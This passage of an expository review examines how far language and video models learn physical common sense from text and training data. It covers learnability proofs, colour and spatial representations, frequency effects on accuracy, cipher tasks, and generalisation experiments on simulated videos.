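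Their second theorem covers languages in which an expression's value depends on context. In their example, each language consists of short programs that test whether a number *n* is less than a hidden number *M*. The value of *M* is different in each language, and infinite in one of them. The learner isn't told which language it has been given, and must work out when the test "*n* is less than *M*" has the same value as "true".

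1. Suppose that *M* is infinite. The test then comes out true for every *n*, so the learner always hears that the two values are the same. It stops after some finite number of questions. Let *N* be the largest *n* it asked about.
2. Now suppose instead that *M* is *N* + 1. Every *n* that the learner asks about is still less than *M*, so it gets the same answers and builds the same representations.
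3. Take the case where *n* is *N* + 1. The test is true in the first language and false in the second. The learner has identical representations for both, so it gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one of them.

This impossibility result holds when the learner must be right in every context after a finite number of questions, with infinitely many languages to choose between. If we relax these conditions, the difficulty may disappear. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find *M* by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

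The problem also arises outside text. Someone who ran the programs and watched the results, but couldn't look up *M*, would be in the same position as the learner after any finite number of runs. Likewise, a child who has seen a thousand objects move with their supports can't rule out that the next one will stay behind. Children must get past this by preferring simple rules, and a language model may be able to do the same.

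### A proof that text can reveal what follows from what

Merrill and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2022. They assumed that the learner knows exactly how probable every text is, rather than having a list of correct answers. A short proof shows that this knowledge is enough to tell whether one sentence entails another.

The simplest version of the proof assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Let *x* be "John has at least two cats" and *y* be "John has at least one cat". A speaker can say *x* twice in any situation where *x* is true, and can say *x* and then *y* in any situation where both are true. Because *x* entails *y*, these are the same situations, so both texts are equally common. Now let *y* be "John has at least three cats". If John has exactly two, a speaker can say *x* twice but can't say *x* and then *y*, which makes the second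 text rarer. In general, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*x* then *y*) = *p*(*x* then *x*).

The full version assumes that speakers weigh how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it, since real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. Repeating a sentence tells the listener nothing new, so how rarely speakers do it reflects only the effort. The test therefore compares *y* after *x* with *y* after *y*.

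The proof assumes that speakers say only what they believe, that listeners take in everything the first time, and that the model's probabilities are exactly right. The last assumption is especially demanding. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting texts in a corpus would require about 10<sup>10</sup> sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3's training data contained. Ten-word sentences would require 10<sup>17</sup>, ten million times as many. A useful learner must therefore generalise to sentences it hasn't seen. In an experiment with an artificial language of seven utterances, they found that even a simple model based on three-word sequences separated entailed from non-entailed sentences better than raw counts did.

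The test works mostly in reverse on models trained on real text, but Merrill and colleagues found in 2024 that the reversed test was more accurate for models that predicted text better. During the training of one 12-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on three collections of sentences rose sharply at about the same time, after roughly a billion tokens. Results for sentences that depended on "and" or "or" mostly matched the original theory. The models had evidently learned something about which sentences follow from which by learning to predict text, even though the theory was wrong about how people write.

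Neither proof covers the example of the pushed table. "The phone was on the table and she pushed the table to the wall" doesn't strictly entail that the phone reached the wall, since it could have slid off, and common sense is mostly about what will probably happen. A further theorem in the 2022 paper is more relevant. It extends the result from entailment to any relation between the meanings of sentences, provided that some text is more probable if the relation holds than if it doesn't, which is the same condition as in the example of the trays and carts. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the relation or guarantee that a computer could find it efficiently.

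### What models have learned about colour and space

Colour makes a good test of indirect learning because psychologists have measured how people perceive it. In the CIELAB colour space, each colour is a point, and the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with the internal representations of colour words in three text-only models. They used the names that 51 people had given to each of 330 colour samples, and put the colour words into identical sentences so that differences in context wouldn't affect the results.

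The researchers first tested whether colours that look alike also have similar representations, so that orange, for example, is closer to red than to blue. The best layers of BERT reached a rank correlation of about 0.25 with human colour space, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. They then trained a simple linear function to predict each colour's position in that space from its representation. This worked much better, explaining up to 78 percentage points more of the variation than the same method did with shuffled colours.

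Text therefore contains information about how colours look that goes beyond statements such as "bananas are yellow". But simple counts of which words occur near each colour word capture much of it, scoring between 70 and 72 on the second measure. A model can learn that orange is close to red without anything like reasoning, because people use the two words in similar contexts.

The correspondence is also weaker for less familiar descriptions. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) used nearly a million colour names that people had invented online, such as "mustard taxi yellow". The match with colour space was generally low, and it fell as the names became more subjective. But when given some examples, the models were surprisingly good at filling in comparisons, and could often identify, for instance, "rotten meat red" as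 darker than "ripe red pepper". A model may be able to compare two colours even if a linear function can't find either colour's exact position.

Researchers have found similar structure for physical space. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 small grids drawn in text, each labelled with a word such as "left" for the position of a marked square. After a few examples, the largest model could often apply direction words that the examples hadn't included. It could also do this when the researchers rotated all the directions consistently, which makes it less likely that the model had memorised such grids. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found that they could estimate the approximate latitude and longitude of places by applying a linear function to the internal representations of Llama 2, a family of text-only models. However, web pages often state coordinates, distances and which country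 a town is in, so geography tests inference less than the grids do.

These studies look inside models, where a researcher may find information that the model never uses. Comparing a model's answers with people's avoids this problem. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations were, given only written descriptions. The models' judgements correlated with people's for all six kinds of sensation. The researchers could also use GPT-4's answers to reconstruct the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, which places notes an octave apart close together because they sound alike.

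In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues reported a less favourable result from ratings of more than four thousand words. Models agreed well with people on ratings such as how pleasant a word is, less well on how strongly people experience something through each sense, and worst on which parts of the body they use to interact with it. Models that had also learned from images did better on the visual ratings. This fits Browning and LeCun's view that language conveys some kinds of knowledge badly. But someone can know that a football moves when kicked without being able to rate, from zero to five, how strongly they associate footballs with their legs.

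People blind from birth know a good deal about colour, most of which they can only have learned through language. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to agree on the usual colour of a particular object, such as a banana. But the two groups reasoned in much the same way about which kinds of object have a typical colour. Both expected two fruits of the same kind to match in colour and two cars of the same kind to differ, and both extended this reasoning to made-up objects. In an earlier study of what animals look like, blind and sighted people differed most over colour. Colour is the easiest feature to put into words, so the two groups should have differed least over it if blind people simply memorised what others told them.

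The banana's colour is an arbitrary fact, which people have to be told if they can't see it. Whether a kind of object has a consistent colour follows from general knowledge about plants and manufacturing. The pushed table is like the second case, since the answer follows from how supports work. This is some evidence that language can provide the premises for such inferences, although blind people also have years of experience handling fruit and cars, which a text-only model lacks.

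### Ranking molecules by their shape

The most demanding recent test concerns chemistry. A molecule can take many shapes as its bonds rotate, and some are more stable than others. In *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models the coordinates of every atom in 30 shapes of each of 27 molecules and asked them to rank each molecule's shapes by stability. To make recall less likely, they rotated the coordinates and included two molecules whose shapes were absent from public data. They also checked that models couldn't recall the energies in the original dataset.

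When models rank arrangements of atoms by stability, a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one 0. Most models from 2024 and early 2025 were close to random. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61, compared with 0.23, 0.72 and 0.93 for three specialised programs. No text could list the stability of every arrangement, so the best models must have learned something general.

The models partly learned a shortcut, which was to treat the shape with more hydrogen bonds as the more stable one. A hydrogen bond is a weak attraction between parts of a molecule, and chemists often write about it. When two shapes differed in their number of hydrogen bonds, the one with more was more stable in 89% of pairs. In the other 11%, GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72, so it mostly put the shapes in the wrong order. But when the number of hydrogen bonds was the same, it still did as well as one of the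 specialised programs. Models generally had more trouble with strain in rings of atoms, which arises from many small distortions and which chemists can't describe as precisely in words.

A model can go well beyond what people have written, but it does so most reliably where people have a clear concept for what matters, as they do for supports and the things on them. But current models also learn from images and automatically checked problems, so nobody can credit results like these to written descriptions alone.

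### Predictions and what happened to them

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly, and concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches. Later that year he co-wrote an article with similar examples from GPT-3. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tried both sets of prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The table shows some of the results.

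| Situation in the prompt | Answer Marcus reported | Answer Alexander got in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five trophies (GPT-2) | Three |
| One cookie on each of four plates | 24 cookies (GPT-2) | Four |
| All the water comes out of a broken bottle | 6–8 drops of beer remain (GPT-2) | A third of a litre remains |
| A little grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice | The drinker dies (GPT-3) | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste |
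| A dining table too wide for a doorway | Saw the door in half (GPT-3) | Take the legs off the table |

Alexander counted five to seven correct answers to the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly they are graded. On the GPT-3 prompts, he counted 4.5 out of six. He also tried a similar example for each prompt, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it hadn't. Some failures seemed to come from the wording. The new model's answer placed keys left in a pub in the speaker's purse, but it gave the right location when Alexander asked about the same situation directly.

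These scores are good evidence that larger models can avoid such mistakes, but they exaggerate how much the models improved. Alexander tested only prompts that an earlier model had failed. Because models choose their words partly at random, even the old model might have got a few right on a second attempt. A fairer comparison would give both models the same new questions. Alexander also marked the answers himself and rephrased some prompts after seeing the model fail.

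Meanwhile, Alexander had bet a reader called Vitor that larger models would fix certain mistakes made by image generators within three years. Vitor thought these mistakes showed that the generators lacked an internal world model. In July 2025, Alexander announced that he had won. The bet was about composing pictures from unusual descriptions, so the result supports his general expectation about scale more than any claim about learning physics from text.

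Marcus and Ernest Davis have since accepted that newer models no longer make GPT-3's specific mistakes. They argue that anyone can fix a particular example, but new ones keep appearing because nobody has found a robust solution. They reported that a later OpenAI model wrote as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth, and confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. Alexander says Marcus may be right that these models lack something essential, but that the published failures don't show it, since the next model usually corrects them.

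New failures are weak evidence about whether models are getting better at common sense. If millions of people use a model that is wrong once in a thousand times, critics will still find plenty of examples. To tell whether models are improving, we need to measure how often they fail on questions chosen by the same method each time.

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could answer the pushed-table question correctly. LeCun's interview, which contains the answer, was online by then, so the training data of any model trained on a later copy of the web may include the exact example. A correct answer from such a model is almost no evidence of inference. The first successes are better evidence, because OpenAI said that most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, before the interview, although it acknowledged including a small amount of later material. So these models probably didn't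 get the answer from LeCun.

That refutes the prediction that no text-trained model would ever learn it, since GPT-3.5 had learned only from text. It doesn't show how GPT-3.5 learned it. The model may have combined sentences about trays and ships, adapted a textbook problem about a truck, or learned it from a plain statement about tables that LeCun didn't know of. Nobody outside OpenAI can search the training data to find out.

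LeCun still says that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they can manipulate language, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text. Besides arguing that text lacks the information, he now objects that developers train models on the common questions, while there is always a "long tail" of others. On those, a model can suddenly seem not to know something very basic because its training didn't include that version of the question.

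This is close to the strong coverage thesis, that models fail on questions with no close variants in their training data, and it is easier to test than a claim about all existing text. One famous example isn't enough to test it, because the example can enter the training data once people discuss it. Researchers would have to specify a kind of question in advance, write new examples after a model's training has ended, and report how many the model gets wrong.

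## How closely does success follow frequency in the training data?

LeCun's point about the long tail of questions implies that a model should do worse on things its training data seldom mentions. Researchers can check this when a developer has published the training data. They count how often something, such as a number, a fact or a kind of object, appears in the data and compare that count with the model's accuracy on questions about it.

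### Log-linear relations

In many of these studies, accuracy rises by about the same number of points each time the count grows tenfold. This relation is log-linear, meaning that accuracy forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *n*.

Here *n* is the number of relevant documents, and each tenfold rise in *n* adds *b* points. The table gives an invented example in which *a* is 15 and *b* is 10.

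| Relevant documents | Accuracy | Extra documents needed for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | – |
| 100 | 35% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 65% | 90,000 |

Each further ten-point gain takes ten times as many extra documents as the one before. The line can't continue past about 300 million documents, where it would reach 100%. It also compares one model's results on questions about common and rare things, so we can't tell from it what would happen if someone wrote more documents about a rare thing and retrained the model.

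### Facts, sums and pictures

The numbers in the table are close to measured ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on trivia questions. It answered 25% correctly when about ten training documents were relevant to the question, and over 55% when about 10,000 were.

A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For the question of where Dante was born, any document naming both Dante and Florence counted. This is a rough measure. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful.

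Accuracy on the rare questions rose only slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, though their introduction gives the figure as 10<sup>15</sup>. The higher figure is over five million times the size of the largest model they tested, and a line fitted to one family of models can't be trusted that far beyond the data.

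Newer models still recall more about well-documented things, but what they say about them is not always more accurate. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts people, places and other entities into three groups by how many statements the public database Wikidata holds about them. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the reference facts it gave, was 47% for the best-documented group and 34% for the other two. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, fell from 69% for the most obscure group to 62% for the best-documented. For DeepSeek V3.2, both measures were higher for better-documented entities.

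Frequency matters for facts such as Dante's birthplace, which nobody can work out without being told. It should matter less for arithmetic, where the same rule applies to every number. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and tested three open models trained on it. They gave the largest, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, two solved examples and then asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50.

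GPT-J got 36% of these right. Its accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers was 78 points higher than on the least frequent tenth, even though the rare numbers also occurred millions of times. It was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23. For addition, where it got 88% right, the gap between frequent and rare numbers was 17 points.

Frequent numbers may also be easier to multiply. People write 10, 20 and 50 more often than 47 or 83, and multiplying by ten only means adding a zero. Razeghi and colleagues said they were not making a causal claim, and one of their tasks showed almost no effect. When GPT-J had to convert decades to years after seeing eight examples, it got 99.6% right, with no gap. Converting years to months, it got 45% right, with a gap of 55 points. The model could evidently apply a very simple rule to common and rare numbers alike. (A model that gets nearly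 everything right can't show a gap, however, so the lack of one means less than it seems to.)

The relation also holds for images. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish and brushing teeth, from standard tests. They counted how many examples in five collections of captioned images had each concept in both the picture and the caption. They tested ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose log-linearly with the count, as did a program's ratings of how good the generators' pictures looked.

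To test rare concepts, the researchers gathered 130,000 photographs of the 290 least frequent ones, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty versions of CLIP scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. But most people would also find it harder to tell a tropical kingbird from similar birds than to recognise a goldfish, so the shortage of training images may not explain the whole difference.

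### Is frequency the cause?

Frequent items could be easier for several reasons besides frequency. A famous poet probably has more and clearer biographies than an obscure one, and their authors will have put the same facts in different words. The answers to common questions may also be easier to guess. Someone who knows only that Dante was an Italian poet might well guess that he was born in Florence.

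Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions with few relevant training documents were simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, and so did language models given the right paragraph. These questions were therefore no harder to understand, although their answers may still have been harder to guess.

A better test is to change the data and retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only a little on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of C4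 and shortened training by the same proportion, so some of the drop may be because the second model was slightly weaker overall.

This is good evidence that documents about a fact cause a model to know it. But the experiment compared training on all the relevant documents with training on none, so it can't show how much of the advantage of ten thousand documents over a hundred comes from their number and how much from their quality or variety.

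Udandarao and colleagues tested another explanation, that frequent concepts do well because the training data is more likely to contain images very similar to the test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, so the similar images had been helping. But accuracy still rose log-linearly with concept frequency, as it also did in models trained on 30 million software-generated captions and images.

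Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed the frequencies in the training data. They tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models, mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model that favours the more frequent name will wrongly choose France. The researchers trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on web text mixed with a small proportion of sentences stating correct comparisons. At intervals, they checked whether the models' choices were best predicted by how often each country had appeared so far, the order of the two names in the question, or the countries' real areas.

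When the added sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models went through three phases, favouring first the more frequent country, then whichever name stood in a particular position, and finally the correct answer. When the researchers evened out how often the countries appeared, the first phase became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. With few or no added sentences, the models never learned it.

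Uneven frequencies can therefore cause mistakes, and not only because the model lacks examples of rare things. The experiment has a weakness, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge. To even out the mentions, they had to choose different documents, which also changed the topics in the training data. They also intervened only on small models and could only observe OLMo-2's largest version, which has 32 billion parameters. Frequency best predicted its choices at the earliest available point in training for 15 of 18 kinds of comparison, and later phases mostly came in the same order.

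Fully trained models keep some of this preference for the familiar. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), Lehmann and colleagues found that models often ranked two entities in an order that contradicted the figures they gave for each. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same multiple-choice question varies widely with how famous the wrong options are. In one example, a model chose Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici, whose Wikipedia page gets fewer views. A model that has learned a fact about something obscure may therefore still answer incorrectly because it favors a better-known alternative.

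### Common tasks and likely answers

Frequency can also affect how well a model carries out a procedure. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that models trained to predict text should do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text. They expected this even when a fixed rule determines the answer.

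The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People on internet forums use this shift to hide spoilers, while tutorials on codes tend to use shifts of 1 and 3. Other shifts are rare. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out that larger shifts take more steps but aren't consistently rarer, so researchers can separate how common a task is from how difficult it is.

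GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences for each of the three common shifts and less than 3% for every other shift. It got 76% right with a shift of 3 but only 2% with a shift of 2, even though a shift of 2 requires less counting. The table shows similar comparisons for other tasks, along with the effects of likely and unlikely text.

| What varied | More probable version | GPT-4 | Less probable version | GPT-4 |
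|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Task | Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Answer | Decode a shift of 13 into an ordinary sentence | 51% | Decode it into an improbable one | 13% |
| Answer | Reverse a list of words into an ordinary sentence | 97% | Reverse it into an improbable one | 53% |
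| Input | Encode an ordinary sentence with a shift of 13 | 21% | Encode an improbable one | 11% |

GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which suggests that reverse sorting isn't harder in itself. C4 mentions those two orders about equally often, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 also did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common shift in C4, which fits the frequency explanation less well. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues had to use public collections, whose proportions may differ from those in the actual training data.

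The mistakes themselves are informative. When the hidden sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 changed the last word to "own". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

*p*(answer given the cipher) ∝ *p*(cipher given the answer) × *p*(answer).

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second is how likely the sentence is regardless of those letters. If a model has barely learned a cipher, many answers seem to fit about equally well, so its choice depends on the second factor. For example, with a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

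In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did almost equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. When asked to form acronyms from the second letters of words, it was correct 99.9% of the time. It's hard to believe that second-letter acronyms were as common as ordinary ones in its training data.

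The effect of task frequency came back when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote far more reasoning when forming acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, though it got both right. Its accuracy on ciphers still depended heavily on the likelihood of the answer, falling from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. A newer model might score close to 100% on all these tasks, and researchers would then need harder ones to find out whether frequency still makes a difference.

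### Recalling facts and following procedures

A model that has learned a rule should depend less on how often a particular case appears in its training data. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring distributional memorisation, their term for how closely a model's output probabilities follow the counts in its training data. They counted how often a phrase from a question and a related phrase from its answer occur together in the corpus.

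The outputs followed the counts most closely on factual questions, where larger models followed them more closely than smaller ones did. On translation and mathematical reasoning, larger models were also more accurate, but their outputs followed the counts less closely. Together, these two changes suggest that the larger models had learned something more general than which phrases go together. The weaker match with the counts would not be enough to suggest this, since a model answering at random would show it too.

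In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much its answer would change if a particular document had a different weight in training. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents mostly differed from question to question. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents usually didn't contain the answer. Many of them showed how to solve that type of problem, for instance with a formula or code, and the same document tended to influence the answers to many problems of that type.

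This is close to component coverage, where the data contains the method and the model has to apply it to new numbers. The model may still have needed the documents, since learning the method may take many demonstrations. The estimates are also approximate, and the researchers could search only a sample of the pretraining data. Even so, the finding is a reason to be careful with frequency counts. The number 23 may be rare while worked examples of multiplication are common, and a study that counts only numbers will miss the examples.

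Language tasks also show both frequency effects and more general learning. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) further trained RoBERTa to tell whether a verb is metaphorical, as in "The committee absorbed the cost", but left 30 verbs out of this training. The model scored 0.82 on verbs it had seen in this training and 0.67 on the missing ones, where random guessing gets about 0.50. It did just as well on the missing verbs when the researchers hid them, so it must have been using the rest of the sentence.

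For the missing verbs, accuracy had no significant correlation with how common the verb is in English (−0.13). For verbs in the extra training, the correlation was 0.42. The first result is weak evidence that frequency doesn't matter, because a sample of 30 verbs could easily be too small to show a modest effect. The verbs were also all fairly common, such as "make", "go" and "collect", and their frequencies came from general word lists, not RoBERTa's training data.

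Context may reduce the influence of frequency. "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation or a guess about where Alex is, and in written American English "must" expresses obligation about 84% of the time. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, found that models given no context tended to favour the more common meaning. On sentences from conversations between mothers and small children, GPT-2's internal representations correctly identified only 26% of the guesses. Adding a few preceding lines raised this to 75% but lowered accuracy on obligations from 80% to 69%. As with the ciphers, the model relied more on frequency when it had less other information.

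### Frequency and common sense

Most of this work tests trivia, arithmetic, ciphers or the names of things in pictures, and very little measures common sense directly. Razeghi and colleagues left common sense for later research because it's difficult to decide what to count. For 24 times 18, an obvious choice is to count how often the numbers appear. For a question about a mug on a tray, a researcher could count the words "mug" and "tray", but that would miss sentences about trunks on a cart, which might be the useful ones.

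According to *CoLoTa* (2025), there was no known earlier work on how rare knowledge affects common-sense reasoning. Its test consists of common-sense questions about obscure entities. These are useful for studying rare knowledge and common-sense reasoning together, but a model can fail a question because it has never learned about the entity, even if its common sense is fine.

The most direct evidence comes from training experiments with everyday vocabulary. Ruzzetti and colleagues had reported in 2026 that models do better on test questions made up of more common words. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, went further by training their own models on different collections of text. They compared each collection with each test using

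cross-entropy = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of the test's words that are the word *w*, and *P*(*w*) is its share of the training text. A word that makes up a thousandth of the training text adds about ten bits for each use, and one that makes up a millionth adds about twenty. A low total means that the words of the test are common in the training text. Across ten tests, models did better when they had learned from collections with lower totals.

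Those collections also differed in quality and subject matter, so Kim and colleagues next worked within a single one. They ranked its documents by how well their words matched seven tests, kept between 20% and 100% of the documents, and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on the same amount of text each time. The more selective they were, the better the models did on those tests, gaining about 14 points for each one-bit drop in the cross-entropy. Four of the tests consist of science questions, and the other three are about physical tasks and what happens next in everyday situations, though Kim and colleagues describe all seven as common-sense tests.

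They also used four tests that had not been used to select documents, including CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, which asks about people's feelings and motives. Average accuracy on these showed no trend. If the selected documents had improved the models' common sense in general, these scores should have risen too. The gains on the tests used for selection may not come from vocabulary alone, though. Documents that share words with questions about household tasks are more likely to be about those tasks, so the models may also have learned more about how to do them.

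## What happens when the training data is known and the test lies outside it?

Researchers can avoid the uncertainties of web text by generating all the training data themselves and training a small model on it from scratch. They then know exactly which cases the model has seen, and can leave out one speed, one combination of objects or one length of problem while keeping the rest the same. The drawback is that the model has learned nothing else, whereas a person looking at an unfamiliar machine already knows how things fall and collide.

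### Moving and colliding shapes

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated scenes of simple shapes. In the simplest scenes, a ball crosses the screen at a constant speed. In others, two balls collide or a ball falls in an arc. Each generator received the first three frames of a scene, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest. A program then measured the speeds in the generated video and compared them with the simulator's.

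After training on three million videos, a model with 310 million parameters had an average error of 0.012 for constant motion at speeds and sizes within the training range, almost as low as the 0.010 measured on the simulator's own videos. Its error outside that range was 0.427. Larger models and more data steadily reduced the error within the range but made no consistent difference outside it. As a mid-sized model's training set grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000 and then three million, its error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

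Where the missing cases lie also matters. Some models were trained only on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4). Given a medium-speed ball, they tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled one of those groups. When the gap between the training speeds was narrower, they mostly got the speed right. In the collision scenes, Kang and colleagues removed blocks from the middle of the grid of starting speeds. The models did well inside these holes and badly beyond the grid's outer edge. The convex hull is a good guide to difficulty here because only two speeds vary, but it is a poor one for images with thousands of coordinates.

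The results were more encouraging when models were tested on new combinations of objects. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as a jar or a standing stick, which makes 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues kept ten for testing and trained models on some or all of the others. People then judged how many of the generated videos were physically implausible.

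| Combinations in training | Model size (parameters) | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the first row included every pair of objects, so the model had seen each kind of object interact with every other kind. It still got two thirds of the new scenes wrong. When the model trained on 60 combinations, every new combination shared three of its four objects with at least seven of them. In this experiment, component coverage was not enough, and the model succeeded when it had near coverage.

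The number of videos also rose with the number of combinations, from 600,000 to six million. But all the models trained for the same number of steps and did about equally well on familiar combinations, so the improvement more likely came from the greater variety. Larger models also did better, though size had not helped with speeds outside the training range.

### Did the models copy the nearest case?

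Kang and colleagues concluded that their models imitated the most similar training video instead of learning a general law. In one experiment, they trained one model on videos of fast balls moving from left to right and another on the same videos plus their mirror images, then tested both on slow balls. The first model made the balls move too fast. The second sometimes made a ball reverse direction soon after the frames it was given, apparently because it had matched the ball to a mirrored video.

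In another experiment, every training video showed either a red ball or a blue square. The researchers then started videos with a blue ball or a red square, and in all 1,400 tests the model turned the ball into a square or the square into a ball. From similar comparisons, they ranked the features that models match on, with colour first, then size, speed and shape. The project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* reports milder effects for some other pairs. When colour conflicted with size, for instance, the size changed only slightly.

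The colour experiment is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Objects in the training videos always kept their shape, and blue objects were always square. The videos fit "objects keep their shape" and "blue things are square" equally well, so the result shows which of two equally supported rules the model followed. The ball that turns round is better evidence, since no ball in the training videos ever changed direction.

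The models could also combine motions from different training videos, rather than only replay whole ones. One model was trained on scenes in which a square moved while a ball stayed still, and on others in which the ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. It could then generate a scene in which both moved correctly at once.

A model may also have learned a physical law that its videos break, as *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) points out. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three larger video generators that had already been trained on other video. They ran each generator's process backwards from videos of possible and impossible events, then trained a simple classifier on the generator's internal state to tell the two apart. For the best generator, the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 50%, no better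 than guessing, when it used the compressed video that goes into the generator.

So the generators had learned something about what is physically possible, but the classifier's success doesn't show that they use this information when they make a video. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) points to a similar gap in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer's internal representations can be compositional even when its behaviour isn't.

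*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes a video generator that was given further training with rewards for obeying Newton's laws. It improved even on higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than this extra training had included. But the generator may have seen such events in its earlier training, so its improvement is weaker evidence of extrapolation than a success by one of Kang's models would have been.

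### Step-by-step reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested the same question on text. Their models learned two operations on strings of letters. One is a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate string, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

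Zhao and colleagues found that the models got everything right when tested on pairs of operations they had seen in training. When trained on three of the four possible ordered pairs, the models got 0.01% right on the fourth. They got nothing right when the test included an operation they had never seen.

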